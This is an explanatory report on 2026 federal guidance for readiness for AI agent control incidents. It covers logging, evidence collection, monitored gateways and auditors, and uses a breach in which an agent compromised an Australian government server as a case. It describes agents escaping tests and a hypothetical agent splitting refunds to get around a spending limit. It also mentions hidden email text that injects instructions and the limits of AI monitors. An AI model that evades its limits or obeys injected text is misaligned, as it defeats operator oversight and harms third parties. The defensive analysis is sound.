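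Governments have been recommending agent logs for some time. On 24 July 2026, five weeks after the Medicare breach and before the Australian government knew of it, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, published advice on AI agents. ASD (2026) recommended monitoring agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, along with "comprehensive logging, auditing and accountability mechanisms". This is sound advice for an organisation that runs agents, but someone else ran the agent in the Medicare breach, so Services Australia needed good logs of its website.

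### The federal key practices

Several AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had escaped from tests. That October, NIST, NSA and CISA released version 1.0 of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives guidance on handling such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments where companies test models.

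All ten practices are voluntary. They are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". They are meant for agents like OpenAI's medical spending agent, and probably not for the shop's support agent, which settles one complaint in ten seconds.

NSA (2026) goes further in its press release and strongly encourages "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices. A vendor could accurately quote that line to the shop, but the practices would still be voluntary advice written mainly for someone else.

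### What counts as a control incident

The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must define the agent's task or maintain human oversight, and the policies can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

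A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Applied to refunds, the definitions might work like this:

| What the agent does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Splits an $1,800 refund into ten payments to get around the $200 limit, without being told to | Control incident, if significant | It defeats a limit that the shop set |
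| Attempts this, but the payment service blocks it | Near-miss | The agent's attempt could have succeeded |
| Splits the refund because hidden text in an email told it to | Not primarily a control incident | An adversary's instruction counts as an instruction |
| Misreads $18 as $180 | Neither | The amount is within the limit, so no control fails |

The cases in the first and third rows could leave identical entries in the payment log. Only the text of the email distinguishes them, so a company cannot apply the definition reliably unless it keeps what the agent read. It also needs a record of blocked attempts to find near-misses. A company that adopts the practices needs both records in practice, and they go well beyond the settings and thresholds that the Cyber AI Profile, in its column for ordinary AI users, recommends logging.

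The definition also covers events that may not be cybersecurity incidents, such as an agent evading its spending limit without any attacker, so the profile mostly misses them. NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that a system or information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source in a control incident, and that one event can be both. The Medicare breach seems to have been both, since OpenAI had asked only for research and the agent compromised somebody else's server. Neither document covers the misread $18, however.

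The press release defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the *user's* intent. That definition would exclude an escape attempt that affected nobody and would seem to include the refund caused by hidden text, which the full document treats differently. A company setting its own criteria should use the full document.

### Evidence and the practices around it

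The ten practices follow the stages of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", is the first of the two in the response stage. The other is about mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. Several preparatory items affect how much evidence there will be to collect:

| Item | Recommendation | Possible use to an investigator |
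|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Give agents clear instructions about the task's scope and restrictions | Saved instructions help show whether an action was uninstructed |
| 1.5 | Route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway | The gateway can keep a log that the harness doesn't write |
| 2.1 | Set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses | Staff know which events to examine |
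| 2.3 | Create a channel for reports from affected outsiders | The victim's evidence reaches the developer |
| 2.4 | Partner with independent external auditors and evaluators | Someone outside the company can examine the records |

The gateway would probably have made the most difference in June. If all of the agent's traffic had passed through a gateway, a request to an Australian government server would have been visible, whatever the agent reported. A strict list of permitted sites, which the same item recommends where possible, might have prevented the breach.

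Preparatory item 1.2 could make evidence harder to keep. It recommends single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the company discards after a run. Discarding them stops an agent from leaving notes or programs for a later run to find, but it destroys any logs left on them. A company that follows this advice should copy its records elsewhere while the agent is working. The same precaution applies to item 1.7, on mechanisms for rapidly terminating an agent, because an abrupt shutdown can lose data the software has not yet saved.

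Collecting evidence is also of limited use if nobody can read it all. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. According to Johnson, Painter attributed this to the volume of data. People probably could not search billions of runs alone. But Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI for this work, and practice 4 is about validating and securing the monitors.

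### Compared with the Cyber AI Profile

The key practices build on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, as the profile does, and cite its codes beside many recommendations. Unlike the profile, they are a finished first version, and they cover evidence in a dedicated practice instead of spreading the advice over many entries.

The profile is more useful to the shop because it is meant for any organisation that uses AI and clearly recommends a unique, traceable identity for each system. The practices come closer to meeting the test of whether an outsider can check a record, because they include advice on external auditors. But how much that advice helps depends on what the auditor is allowed to inspect and when.

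More detailed federal advice on evidence may follow. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents in May, and NIST published a report of the findings on 2 November. The bulletin announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST also wants to update its general guidelines on incident response and clarify which tasks belong to developers, deployers and users. In the Medicare case, Services Australia does not fit neatly into any of these groups because it was not using the agent.

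Besides the channel for outside reports, the practices include coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), and notifying the government and sharing information publicly (practices 9 and 10). But a developer has to notice an incident before it can coordinate with anyone, and it can decline to follow voluntary advice. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. An organisation in Services Australia's position can protect itself better by keeping its own server logs for longer than the 83 days the agency waited for OpenAI's email.
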